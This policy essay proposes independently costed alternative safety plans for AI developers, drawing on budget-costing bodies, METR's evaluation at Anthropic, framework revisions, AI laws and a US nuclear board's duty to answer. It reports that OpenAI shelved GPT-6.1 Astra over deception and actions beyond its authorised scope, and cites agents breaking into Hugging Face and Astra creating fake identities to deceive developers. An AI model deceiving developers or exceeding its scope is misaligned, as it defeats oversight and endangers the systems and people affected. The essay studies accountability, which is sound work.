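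The dispute was mainly about pay equity, the rules under which workers in mostly female occupations can claim that they are underpaid. The governing coalition had narrowed the scheme, and Labour promised to restore it. Christopher Luxon, the prime minister, said that $8.5 billion of the cost was unfunded, and cited a Treasury estimate of around $11 billion for the old scheme. Labour replied that its plan included $10.5 billion it had not yet allocated. Luxon said that using this money would leave nothing for schools, police or defence. His finance minister, Nicola Willis, called the plan "fraudulent".

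The two sides disagreed less about the numbers than their language suggested. If the figures cover the same years, Labour could have paid the $8.5 billion and kept $2 billion for everything else. Voters might reasonably think $2 billion is too little, but that is a different complaint from fraud. Both sides also forecast a surplus by 2028/29. Government spending would later fall to 29.8% of national income under the government's forecast and 30.4% under Labour's. A referee that both parties accepted could have set this out on one page. The Treasury had supplied a number, but nobody both parties accepted had applied it to Labour's plan.

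Barbara Edmonds, Labour's finance spokesperson, would not say how much the plan set aside for pay equity, because that would reveal Labour's "bargaining envelope". Luxon would not give the government's figure either. This is a fair reason for secrecy, and it applies to AI companies too. If a company published the most it would pay for outside testing, testers would soon charge that much. A costing body could see the figure in confidence and report only whether the plan contains enough money to cover it.

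Ireland's Parliamentary Budget Office applies the same method to the government and the opposition. For the 2024 budget, it examined the tax and welfare packages of the government and four opposition parties, using economic models to cost a large part of each, according to the Houses of the Oireachtas (2024), the Irish parliament. In a September 2026 report on proposals for the 2026 budget, the office found that the opposition's proposals would have brought households larger income gains, and that Sinn Féin would have given the health department more than the government did, The Irish Times reported. Opposition parties could not have expected people to believe these findings if they had made them about their own proposals.

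However, the September report came out eleven months after the budget it covered. It can help voters judge which parties' sums are reliable, but it came too late to affect the decision. A costing of AI safety measures would have the same problem if it appeared after the model was on sale. Official checking doesn't guarantee good data, either. In its alternative budget for 2026, Ireland's Labour party complained that officials had given the opposition no estimate of what it would cost to keep existing services going.

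### Who could check an AI plan

| Candidate | Independence | Funding | Staff | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing institute | Separate from the company, but a new government can change its purpose | Taxpayers | Technical experts, with less experience of company finances | Often voluntary, so the company can reduce it |
| Nonprofit evaluator such as METR | Owns no part of the company, but needs its cooperation | Donations, plus free use of companies' models | A small team that knows how to test models | By agreement with each company |
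| Accountancy or consulting firm | Works for the company and may want more business from it | Fees from the company | Many people who can check contracts and payrolls | Wide, under contract |
| Charity that uses public documents | High | Grants | About twenty people, on the British model | None |

Anthropic has tried two of these. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would get "employee-like access", and named the consulting firm Accenture and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio as further evaluators. The company says evaluators should hold no equity in the developer and not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture has had a commercial partnership with Anthropic since December 2025, which makes it doubtful that the firm meets these criteria.

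METR is not a perfect fit either. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all given it access and tokens, the units in which companies measure the use of their models. METR uses these for its research and engineering as well as its evaluations. Even so, a METR review in May 2026 found that an Anthropic report on the risks of automating AI research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey had too small a sample (METR, 2026). Three months later, METR staff were working inside Anthropic with its internal data. This single case doesn't prove that companies won't retaliate against critics, but it is better evidence than a promise not to retaliate.

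In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing personally, doubts that outsiders are ready to "audit" anything. Cotra points out that companies do not make standardised claims about risk and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. This is a serious objection to auditing a plan's benefits, but a less serious one to auditing its costs, because chip-hours, salaries and release dates are ordinary business records. A costing body for AI would mostly need accountants who understand chips, plus a few researchers to judge how long a test should take. They would still have to guess how many customers would leave during a delay.

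Whoever checks the costs will hold secrets that others want. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers had stolen a key that let them run public AI models at its expense. In May attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but counts both incidents as near misses. An evaluator that held several developers' release calendars would be a more attractive target than any single developer, and a developer could reasonably refuse access until the evaluator's security was good enough.

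### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research is the closest existing case to a confidential costing of a developer. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews and studied data on benchmarks, headcount, AI use and computing power for training. It took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. METR also saw forecasts for a future model, according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). A costing body would need several of these records to establish a baseline.

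METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

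METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the top that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The agreement allowed Anthropic to redact any non-public information, and allowed METR to disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

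The missing evidence makes some conclusions harder to check than others. An outsider can dispute the 1.9 figure because the index and the range of results are public. But METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and its reasons for thinking AI the main cause are redacted, as Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra had not seen the full version either, despite working at METR. Anthropic also removed the analysis of what might slow the acceleration. Mowshowitz accepts redactions as necessary to get a report at all, but wants Congress to demand the full text.

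METR writes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were uncertain how to put it together, so another team might have reached a different conclusion from the same files. When the public cannot check the evidence, a second evaluator with the same access would be worth its cost, at least for the most important figures.

Even so, the access revealed something no outsider could have found. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, which gave a central estimate of just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97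 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

A company could misrepresent a cost in the same way, by publishing "over $100 million" for a delay when its internal estimate was $105 million and falling. Someone who has read both the public and private versions can object without revealing the private one.

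The terms of access vary a good deal. For a lighter review, METR staff read only the internal version of the August report, and Anthropic could redact their work or block its publication but did neither, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Under the October arrangement, six METR staff have nearly the same access as the company's own risk team, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*). In these examples, the team that saw more could publish a smaller share of what it saw. That is probably a good trade, as long as the company cannot suppress the conclusion.

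### Publishing a checked cost

A costing agreement for AI could borrow from each of these arrangements. The author would submit a draft in confidence and revise it, as Australian parties do. The company would have a deadline for supplying data, since the Institute for Government warns that costing bodies depend on clear terms of access and prompt replies. The company could redact amounts, but not the checker's verdict on a line or the fact that it had withheld something.

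Time is a harder problem, because CPB needs three and a half months and METR took eleven weeks over one question, while an outside author is likely to get far less notice. To prepare, the costing body could agree standard prices with the company twice a year for an hour on each type of chip, a month of an engineer's time and a week's delay. Ireland's tax authority publishes a similar "ready reckoner", which any party can use to see what common tax changes would raise or cost.

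CPB's advice about direction and relative size also suggests how to publish a result without giving away secrets. The checker can say that a cost is higher or lower than the author's figure, and roughly by how much, without revealing the sales forecast behind it. For the invented plan with the four-week delay, the published check might look like this:

| Line | Author's figure | Checker's entry |
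|---|---|---|
| Diverted computing power | $250m | Checked against contracts and usage records. Correct to within 20% |
| Four-week delay | $150m | Checked. The company's internal figure is higher, by less than half. The company withheld the amount |
| Customers who do not come back | $195m | Unvalidated. The company has no usable records of earlier delays |

Readers would learn from this that the delay costs between $150 million and $225 million, and that nobody has measured the largest source of uncertainty. If the company then rejected the delay as unaffordable, it would have to explain why that amount was too much.

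## Publishing the plan before a release and keeping its text fixed

An alternative safety plan has to come out before the release it concerns, but outside authors rarely know when a release is coming. A dated plan also proves little if somebody can change its text later without readers noticing.

### Three ways to set the date

The simplest choice is to publish on fixed dates, such as 1 March and 1 September. This requires no cooperation from the company, and the costing body could update its standard prices on the same dates. It also suits frequent releases, because one plan can cover every model due in the next six months. But the plan goes out of date. For example, an author who published in March 2026 would have written the plan before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July.

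A plan could instead be due a set number of days before each release. OpenAI's schedule in autumn 2026 suggests that such plans could come due in quick succession. The company released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and GPT-6 Sol and Luna about three weeks later. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), it planned to follow them with GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Under a thirty-day rule, the plan for Astra would have been due on 4 August and the plan for Sol and Luna in late August, before Astra was released. A third would have been due within weeks. The company would also have had to announce each release date more than a month ahead, which would help competitors time their own launches.

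The third option is a trigger, such as a capability threshold in the developer's safety framework. OpenAI said on 7 August that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that the model had reached that level. Under the company's framework, a model is at the critical level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

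A plan triggered by the August announcement of doubt could have appeared up to 27 days before the release, but one triggered by the September confirmation could have appeared only two days before. An author who uses a threshold should therefore count from the day the company can't rule out that it has been crossed. The company still decides when to run the test and when to tell the public.

### Models already at work inside the company

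A model can do harm before its release. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks to better isolate and monitor its systems. It kept certain larger training runs for future versions of Astra on hold longer, and restarted a large one on 28 August, six days before customers got the first Astra model.

OpenAI has moved some checks to earlier stages. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes an alignment test that can block a model before OpenAI uses it internally. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and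 external deployment.

A plan timed only from the public release would miss the first two of those stages. Timing it from the first internal use would be better, but outsiders can't see when that happens, so the company would have to announce it or tell the costing body in confidence.

It would probably work best for the author to publish a full plan twice a year and add a short supplement whenever the company starts using a more capable model internally or can't rule out that a model has reached a capability threshold. The supplement would contain only the lines of the plan affected by that event. This would keep the workload manageable when a company releases three models in two months, and the author would not need to know release dates in advance.

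### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and the company confirmed it the same day. According to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026), OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model showed high levels of deception and would go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back.

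A release decision can change within weeks of the planned date, even when the change is awkward. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, points out that the news came a day before DevDay, OpenAI's developer conference. A plan published in mid-September might still have been early enough to influence the company. However, a capability trigger might never have produced a plan, because the reported problem was the model's behaviour, not a new ability.

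Outsiders learned the general reasons for the decision but little they could check. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and one of whether it reported its actions properly. The company's phrase "didn't quite meet the bar" suggests a narrow miss, while "high levels of deception" suggests a wide one, and neither comes with a number. Gangwar called the decision a cancellation, while NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) called it a delay. Both descriptions are partly right, since OpenAI intends to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model.

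Judging a model by comparing it with its predecessor is also hard. On 1 September OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. In 56% of attempts at one simulated test, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get into surrounding systems instead of solving its assigned task, and Astra never did. But on the day OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that, in simulations it ran, Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models, for example by creating fake identities to deceive developers. Jackson, who quotes the report, adds that the model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation.

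Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision but objects that a private company made it and that the public has to take the company's word for what happens next. An alternative plan could have set out a standard in advance, such as holding back any model that exceeds its authorised scope in more than 1% of runs on a named test. Readers would then have known what to ask for on 28 September, although the company would still have made the decision. The plan should also name the base model, so that its measures still apply if the company drops one version and releases another.

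### What the law requires developers to publish

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its fullest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. They must publish a safety framework and, for each new frontier model, a report covering their assessment of catastrophic risks and the part that outside evaluators played. The report is due by the model's release, so anyone writing an alternative plan who waits for it may have no time left to publish before the release. Developers must also send California's emergency services office summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, but don't have to publish them.

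New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended in 2026, it closely follows the California law.

The European Union's AI Act sets the legal duties, and companies can show that they meet them by following the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies send most of the safety documents under the code to the European Commission's AI Office. They publish only summaries, and only where these are necessary to assess or reduce a risk.

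| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties under the AI Act since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| At release | Public report on the model | Public report on the model | Report to the AI Office |
| After a material change to the framework | New text and a justification, published within 30 days | The same | A changelog explaining how and why, and the update to the AI Office within five business days |
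| Maximum penalty | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for later violations | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |
| Costs of measures | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Rejected alternatives | Not required | Not required | Not required |

The American penalties are small for companies of this size. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned $1 million in revenue about every eight minutes. The maximum European penalty could be a serious loss, though a company that departs from the code can still argue that it complied with the AI Act in some other way.

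None of the three would produce an alternative safety plan. In California, a developer that dropped a test from its framework would have to justify the change, but would not have to say what keeping the test would have cost.

### A federal proposal with a deadline

On 2 June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law, and Khan (2026) examines it provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. The blueprint would mainly require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, to evaluate frontier models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed a deadline the developer could release the model anyway. Khan concludes that the requirement would bind developers only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with them.

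Even a weak evaluation of this kind would help an outside author. If CAISI announced the start of each one, critics would have a public date to work from and time to publish before the release. But the blueprint would also override state laws such as SB 53. Khan warns that if Congress did this before the federal methods existed, the state duties would disappear with no working replacement. Authors could then lose the published frameworks they use to reconstruct a developer's baseline.

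The blueprint is a company's proposal, not a bill. Eight days later Anthropic proposed a stricter system, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests.

### Changes that companies do not announce

Authors also need to know whether a published framework has changed in meaning since they read it. For *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version that could be found of twelve developers' safety frameworks, along with each company's own account of what it had changed. Seven of the companies had published at least two labelled versions. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments through them.

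A commitment here is any statement that binds the company to a practice, however loosely, from "must" down to "may". For each one in the older version, Zhu looked for its counterpart in the newer version and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or moved it. Commitments that appeared only in the newer version counted as additions. A change was material if it altered at least one of six things:

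- what the commitment covers
- the threshold or event that triggers it
- who carries it out
- how firmly it binds the company
- what the company will disclose
- what follows from a result

If a change made a commitment stronger in one respect and weaker in another, Zhu counted it as weaker.

The next step was to read only the company's account of the revision and check whether a reader could learn from it that the commitment had changed, and in which direction. The following three changes each weakened a commitment.

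| Company | Older version | Newer version | Company's account | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Do not release a high-risk model | Release it if safeguards reduce the risk enough | States the change | Announced |
| Microsoft | Discuss improvements to the framework every six months | At least every twelve months | "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations" | Partially announced |
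| OpenAI | Continue to enable outside research and government access | A discretionary clause on outside evaluation | None of its twelve items mentions this | Silent |

Readers of Microsoft's entry learn that the timing changed, but not that the company had doubled the interval. A partial announcement like this counts as silent under Zhu's strict standard but not under the lenient one.

Eight of the twelve pairs came with an account of the revision. The other four were from xAI, which published no account. In the eight pairs with an account, 252 of 392 material changes (64%) were silent under the strict standard and 118 (30%) under the lenient one. The strict rate ranged from 48% for Google DeepMind's latest revision to 86% for Microsoft's. The result depends partly on how finely one divides a document. When Zhu counted whole sections instead of single commitments, the strict rate fell to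 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

Across all twelve pairs, 230 of the 306 changes to existing commitments (75%) weakened, removed or moved a commitment. Companies also added 173 new commitments. Counting these, the 230 make up 48% of all material changes.

Under the strict standard, 70% of the weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of the strengthenings. Under the lenient standard, the rates were nearly equal, at 33% and 30%. Companies usually gave some hint of a weakening but were less likely to state it plainly than a strengthening. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive, and the people who write changelogs may emphasize additions because they are proudest of them.

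Anthropic's explanation of its largest revision, which loosened its promises to act alone, ran to more than 14,000 words but did not mention 58 of the 86 material changes under the strict standard. For a smaller revision, Anthropic published a redline, a copy of the text with every edit marked. The redline showed all five material changes, while the company's prose summaries left two of them unclear.

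#### How far to trust the counts

Language models did most of the coding. A Claude model helped with the first pass through all 710 commitments, and Zhu individually checked 244 of them. The same model then coded all the commitments three more times. Zhu re-examined the 249 commitments on which any of these runs disagreed with the earlier codes, and fresh copies of the model coded those again without seeing the previous answers. Two other Claude models then coded a sample of fifty.

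These two agreed closely with Zhu about which changes were material. They agreed much less about whether a company had announced a change, scoring about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. That is below 0.667, the usual minimum for even a tentative conclusion. Most of the disagreements were between "announced" and "partially announced", and the strict standard depends on that distinction. Zhu was the only human coder. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies in the study.

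The strict figure changed little after the checks, from 67% to 64%. The lenient figure fell from 53% to 30% because Zhu reclassified silent changes as partial announcements, so it is best treated as a rough estimate. Neither figure can be compared with other fields, because nobody has applied the same measure to standards in areas such as aviation or banking. But the individual examples do not depend on the coders, since Zhu quotes both versions of the text.

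### Keeping the text fixed

An alternative plan needs better records than these, because a successor may have to answer it a year after it was written. Each measure should keep the same number in every later version. If the author withdraws a measure, its number should stay in the plan, marked "withdrawn", so that nobody can reuse it.

Every version also needs a date and a new label, even if it only makes a small correction. Zhu found nine framework files that companies had replaced without changing the label. Most of the edits were trivial, but Meta made two material changes under the label "version 1.1", so two people could have read that version and found different commitments. One of the changes narrowed the framework's scope from models that matched or exceeded the most capable existing ones to only those that exceeded them.

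Old versions of a plan should stay online. Anthropic published a changelog for four versions of its compliance framework, a companion to its main safety policy, but withdrew the first three texts, so readers can't check the changelog against them. An author can guard against such gaps by leaving copies with an outside archive. Publishing a hash of each file also helps. A hash is a short code that anyone can compute from the file, and it changes if even one character is altered.

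With each new version, the author should publish a redline and a list of every material change. Readers can use the redline to check that the list is complete, and the list saves them from searching through spelling corrections. Zhu wants the law to require companies to list every material change to their frameworks, with its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. The following example of a list for an alternative plan uses invented entries based on the earlier budget line for repairing safeguards.

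| Line | Version 1.0, 1 March | Version 1.1, 20 March | Direction | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7, trigger | A method gets past a safeguard in more than 5% of attempts | More than 3% | Stronger. The author now expects four repairs a year instead of three, so the yearly cost rises from $2.4m to $3.2m | Testers found several methods that work about 4% of the time |
| 7, deadline | Repair within 30 days | Within 45 days | Weaker | The company showed that some repairs require retraining |
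| 9 | Three weeks of outside testing | Withdrawn | Removed | The company has adopted it |

The plan should also record which version of the developer's framework its author used. For example, the framework might promise two weeks of testing when the author proposes five, a difference of three weeks. If the company later quietly cut its promise to one week, the difference would grow to four. Without the older framework, a new chief executive could conclude that the author had underestimated the extra time.

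### Secrecy

Publishing a safety measure can reveal the weakness it is meant to fix. If a line in the plan proposes repairing a filter because a certain kind of prompt defeats it, readers would learn how to defeat the filter. The author should leave the method out of the plan and report it to the company. OpenAI did something similar in September, when it announced that Astra had found and used two previously unknown software flaws but reserved the technical details for the software's maintainers.

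Trade secrets are harder to protect. Costing a plan requires the release date, the size of the training run and the share of chips used for safety research, any of which could help a competitor. Publishing broad ranges and having the costing body check the exact figures in confidence would keep most of those figures secret. Publishing on the fixed calendar would avoid revealing release dates, whereas publishing a set number of days before release would reveal that a launch was near.

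The more serious danger is that companies will use secrecy to hide embarrassing facts. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets and material that could harm security, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. OpenAI's blueprint would also allow "appropriate redactions". Khan objects that the permitted categories could cover almost anything, and that the blueprint's annual audit would not examine what a company had left out. Khan proposes that companies file the complete version with a regulator and that somebody be given the power to settle disputes about redactions.

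That would work for an alternative plan too. The public version would keep every line number and mark anything the author had removed, and the confidential version would go to the costing body or a regulator. If the author published a hash of the confidential version on the same day, anyone who later obtained the file could check that it hadn't changed. Some measures might be too sensitive to describe publicly at all, and for those the public would have to rely on whoever held the full text.

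### Whether publication makes companies promise less

A company that has to publish every promise, and list each time it weakens one, may decide to promise less. SB 53 strengthens this incentive because it penalises a large developer for failing to follow its own framework, and a vague framework is harder to break. Microsoft cited regulatory obligations as its reason for changing how often it reviews its framework. Until June 2026, xAI promised to keep its models' rate of dishonest answers on a test called MASK below 50%, which was a lenient target. It then replaced the number with a general statement about acceptable risk.

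But Zhu's data do not show a general retreat from commitments after SB 53 took effect. Weakenings, removals and relocations made up 78% of the changes to existing commitments in the six revisions before 1 January 2026 and 72% in the six after it. Companies added 52 new commitments in the earlier group and 121 in the later one. Meta alone accounts for 57 of those 121, and twelve revisions are too few to show what the law caused. Still, if publication duties had discouraged companies from making commitments, one would expect them to have added fewer after the law took effect.

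The objection also applies less to an alternative plan than to a safety framework, because a critic rather than the company writes the plan. Even if the company keeps its own promises vague, the critic's plan will still specify a repair within 30 days.

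## Requiring a written acceptance or rejection

A company can ignore even a precise plan if nobody requires it to answer. If it does reply, it can criticise only the weakest lines, as James Geoghegan could with Sinn Féin's budget. The closest working model of a duty to answer a whole plan comes from the American nuclear weapons programme.

Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988 to advise the Secretary of Energy on safety at the plants that handle nuclear weapons and their materials. The Department of Energy both owns and regulates these plants. In the programme's earlier decades, contractors tended to treat official safety orders as "goals" to meet over time, according to *The First 20 Years*, a Library of Congress history of the board. The board has about 110 staff and covers roughly 100 facilities, according to *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025),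 a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. It can't make rules or impose penalties, so its advice carries weight mainly because the Secretary has to answer it in writing.

Like the safety board, an outside critic of an AI company has no power over an organization that largely judges its own safety. The critic also lacks the board's legal right to see documents and visit sites.

### The American procedure, step by step

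Title 42 of the U.S. Code sets out the procedure:

1. **Draft.** The safety board sends the Secretary a draft with its findings and data at least 30 days before the final version. The Secretary may comment. Congress added this step in 2013.
2. **Publication.** The safety board publishes the final recommendation in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and the public has 30 days to comment.
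3. **First answer.** Within 45 days of publication, the Secretary must accept or reject the recommendation, in whole or in part, and describe what the department will do. The safety board can allow up to 45 days more. The Secretary publishes the answer, and the public can comment again.
4. **Reply to a rejection.** If the Secretary rejects any part, the safety board must reaffirm or revise its recommendation. It has no deadline for this.
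5. **Final decision.** The Secretary then has 30 days to decide. The department publishes the decision with its reasoning and reports both to six committees of Congress.
6. **Implementation plan.** For whatever the Secretary has accepted, the department owes the safety board a plan within 90 days of publishing the decision, or 135 if it explains the delay to Congress. It should carry out the plan within a year, or tell Congress why it can't.

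In an emergency, the President decides instead of the Secretary. The Secretary can also decline to carry out an accepted measure by reporting to the President and Congress that the budget makes it impracticable or that it would interfere with required weapons production.

The draft stage lets the Department of Energy correct mistakes before anyone has taken a public position. The department's staff guidance, the *Desk Reference*, tells officials to check the facts in a draft but not to say yet whether the department will accept it. Officials should also estimate a recommendation's cost and its contribution to safety before the Secretary replies. The procedure does not require them to publish those estimates, so readers may never learn what the department thought a rejected measure would cost.

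### Recommendation 2020-1

In August 2018 the department proposed changes to its main nuclear safety rule. Under one of them, it would no longer have to approve yearly updates to each facility's safety analysis. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board thought the changes would weaken the rule. Its *Recommendation 2020-01* (2020) asked the department, in 11 numbered items, to keep the yearly approvals, plan upgrades for ageing buildings and tighten several other requirements.

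The safety board published Recommendation 2020-1 on 13 March 2020. The Department of Energy asked for the extra 45 days and answered on 11 June, the last day allowed. Dan Brouillette, then Secretary, called the answer a partial acceptance. *DOE Response to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board Recommendation 2020-1* (2020) lists eight rejections and three partial acceptances. Brouillette rejected five items because the department was already considering the subject in its current rulemaking, and three because the subject was outside that rulemaking. Almost any item could be rejected on one of those two grounds. However, the department defended its position on the first five at some length and promised to analyse whether the other three called for a further change to the rule.

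The department finished its new rule in October 2020. The safety board took almost a year to reply to the rejection. On 1 June 2021 it sent a revised list of 13 items to Jennifer Granholm, Energy Secretary under a new president, who had 30 days to decide. In a letter of 2 August, the Department of Energy (2021) said it needed more time, although the procedure allows no extension at this stage. Granholm decided on 8 September, after 99 days.

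The Secretary of Energy accepted all 13 items, but the Department of Energy's *Report on the Secretary of Energy's Final Decision* (2021) shows how little an acceptance can commit anyone to. For nine of them, the department promised to evaluate or analyse the matter before deciding what to change. For three of those nine, it said it "cannot commit to a specific outcome", because American law does not let an agency settle a new rule before following the required procedure. That is a fair legal point, but in 2020 the department had rejected an item on "defense-in-depth" (several independent layers of protection) while promising a regulatory analysis. In 2021 it accepted a similar item and promised the same analysis in almost the same words.

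Connery (2021), the safety board's chair, acknowledged the acceptance but noted that some responses "do not fully embrace" what it had recommended.

Acceptance still had consequences that rejection would not have had. The Department of Energy's *Implementation Plan for Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board Recommendation 2020-1* (2022) named Garrett Smith as the manager responsible for it, and the department delivered the promised analysis in March 2023. Anyone could also measure the delays from the dates in the department's public log of the correspondence, *Recommendation 2020-1, Nuclear Safety Requirements*. The plan arrived on 27 June 2022, about twelve weeks after the latest date the law allowed.

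The department had completed 11 of the plan's 17 milestones by October 2024. That December, the Department of Energy (2024) postponed a new nuclear safety order to March 2025 and a revised standard for approving safety documents to June. It missed those dates too. In its latest report to Congress, the Department of Energy (2026) said work on its standards and directives was "on pause to address Executive Orders".

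One Secretary rejected most of the recommendation, the next accepted all of it, and the work stalled under a third. The change of Secretary doesn't fully explain why the answer changed in 2021, because the safety board had also rewritten its items and the department had finished its rule. Both letters named the same contact, Matthew Moury. A new leader's answer may depend a good deal on the staff who drafted the previous one.

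### Why almost every recommendation counted as accepted

The safety board has issued about sixty recommendations since 1990. When the Department of Energy refused one in September 2019, the campaign group Savannah River Site Watch said that the department had never rejected one before. This can be true only of complete rejections, because in 2011 the board concluded that the department was rejecting one of its items on a waste treatment plant. Still, the acceptance rate was close to 100% over almost thirty years, which any author of an alternative safety plan would welcome.

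Recommendation 2019-1 is one reason to distrust such a rate. It concerned the Pantex Plant in Texas, where workers assemble and dismantle nuclear weapons. The department accepted it in April 2019. Four months later, after reading the implementation plan, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2019) wrote that the department had "de facto rejected" parts of the recommendation. By reaffirming the original, the board obliged the Secretary to make a final decision. In January 2024 the department reported that all the work was complete, and the board closed the matter a year later, so the challenge may have helped, though slowly.

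The recommendation that the department openly refused, 2019-2, concerned a plant in South Carolina that handles tritium, a radioactive gas used in nuclear weapons. In some possible accidents, workers' calculated radiation doses exceeded 6,000 rem, more than ten times a dose that can kill. The department answered that it was already dealing with the problem, and did not dispute the analysis.

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2019) reaffirmed the recommendation in December and gave three objections to that answer. Nobody had shown that the existing plans would reduce the risk enough. Several of the plans belonged to contractors, and the department had not committed itself to them. Many would take years, with no extra protection for workers in the meantime. The same objections apply to an AI company that rejects a measure because it is "already working on it".

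Brouillette had become Secretary only days before, but the final answer came from Lisa Gordon-Hagerty, the head of the department's nuclear weapons agency. It took 29 days and rejected the recommendation again. She had also delivered the first rejection, which a later notice in the Federal Register (2020) described as "a full non-acceptance". ExchangeMonitor's *Energy Dept. Again Rejects DNFSB Tritium Recommendation* (2020) points out that Congress could ask questions but could not force the department to accept.

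The staff of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board then went back to the department's reasons in *Staff Evaluation of NNSA's Proposed and Ongoing Actions for Improving Safety* (2020), which set out how far each promised action had progressed by May 2020. Without the department's written reasons, the staff would have had no list of actions to check.

### Other duties to give reasons

| | Who must answer | Deadline | What the answer must contain |
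|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safety board | US Secretary of Energy | 45 days, or up to 90 | Acceptance or rejection, in whole or in part, and planned actions |
| Climate Change Committee | British government | Normally 15 October for the yearly progress report | A response to the points raised, and reasons for any carbon budget that departs from the advice |
| National Transportation Safety Board | US Secretary of Transportation | 90 days | Full adoption, partial adoption or refusal, with a timetable or reasons |
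| UK Corporate Governance Code | Companies listed in London | Annual report | An explanation of each departure from the code |

Britain's Climate Change Committee recommends a limit on the country's greenhouse gas emissions for each five-year period, and a government that sets a different limit must publish its reasons. Governments set the first six limits at the recommended level. But they set each one years ahead, so the ministers who agreed to it could expect their successors to make most of the cuts. In July 2024 the committee found credible plans for only a third of the emission cuts needed to meet Britain's 2030 target. Labour had entered government two weeks earlier and had to respond to a report mostly about its Conservative predecessors.

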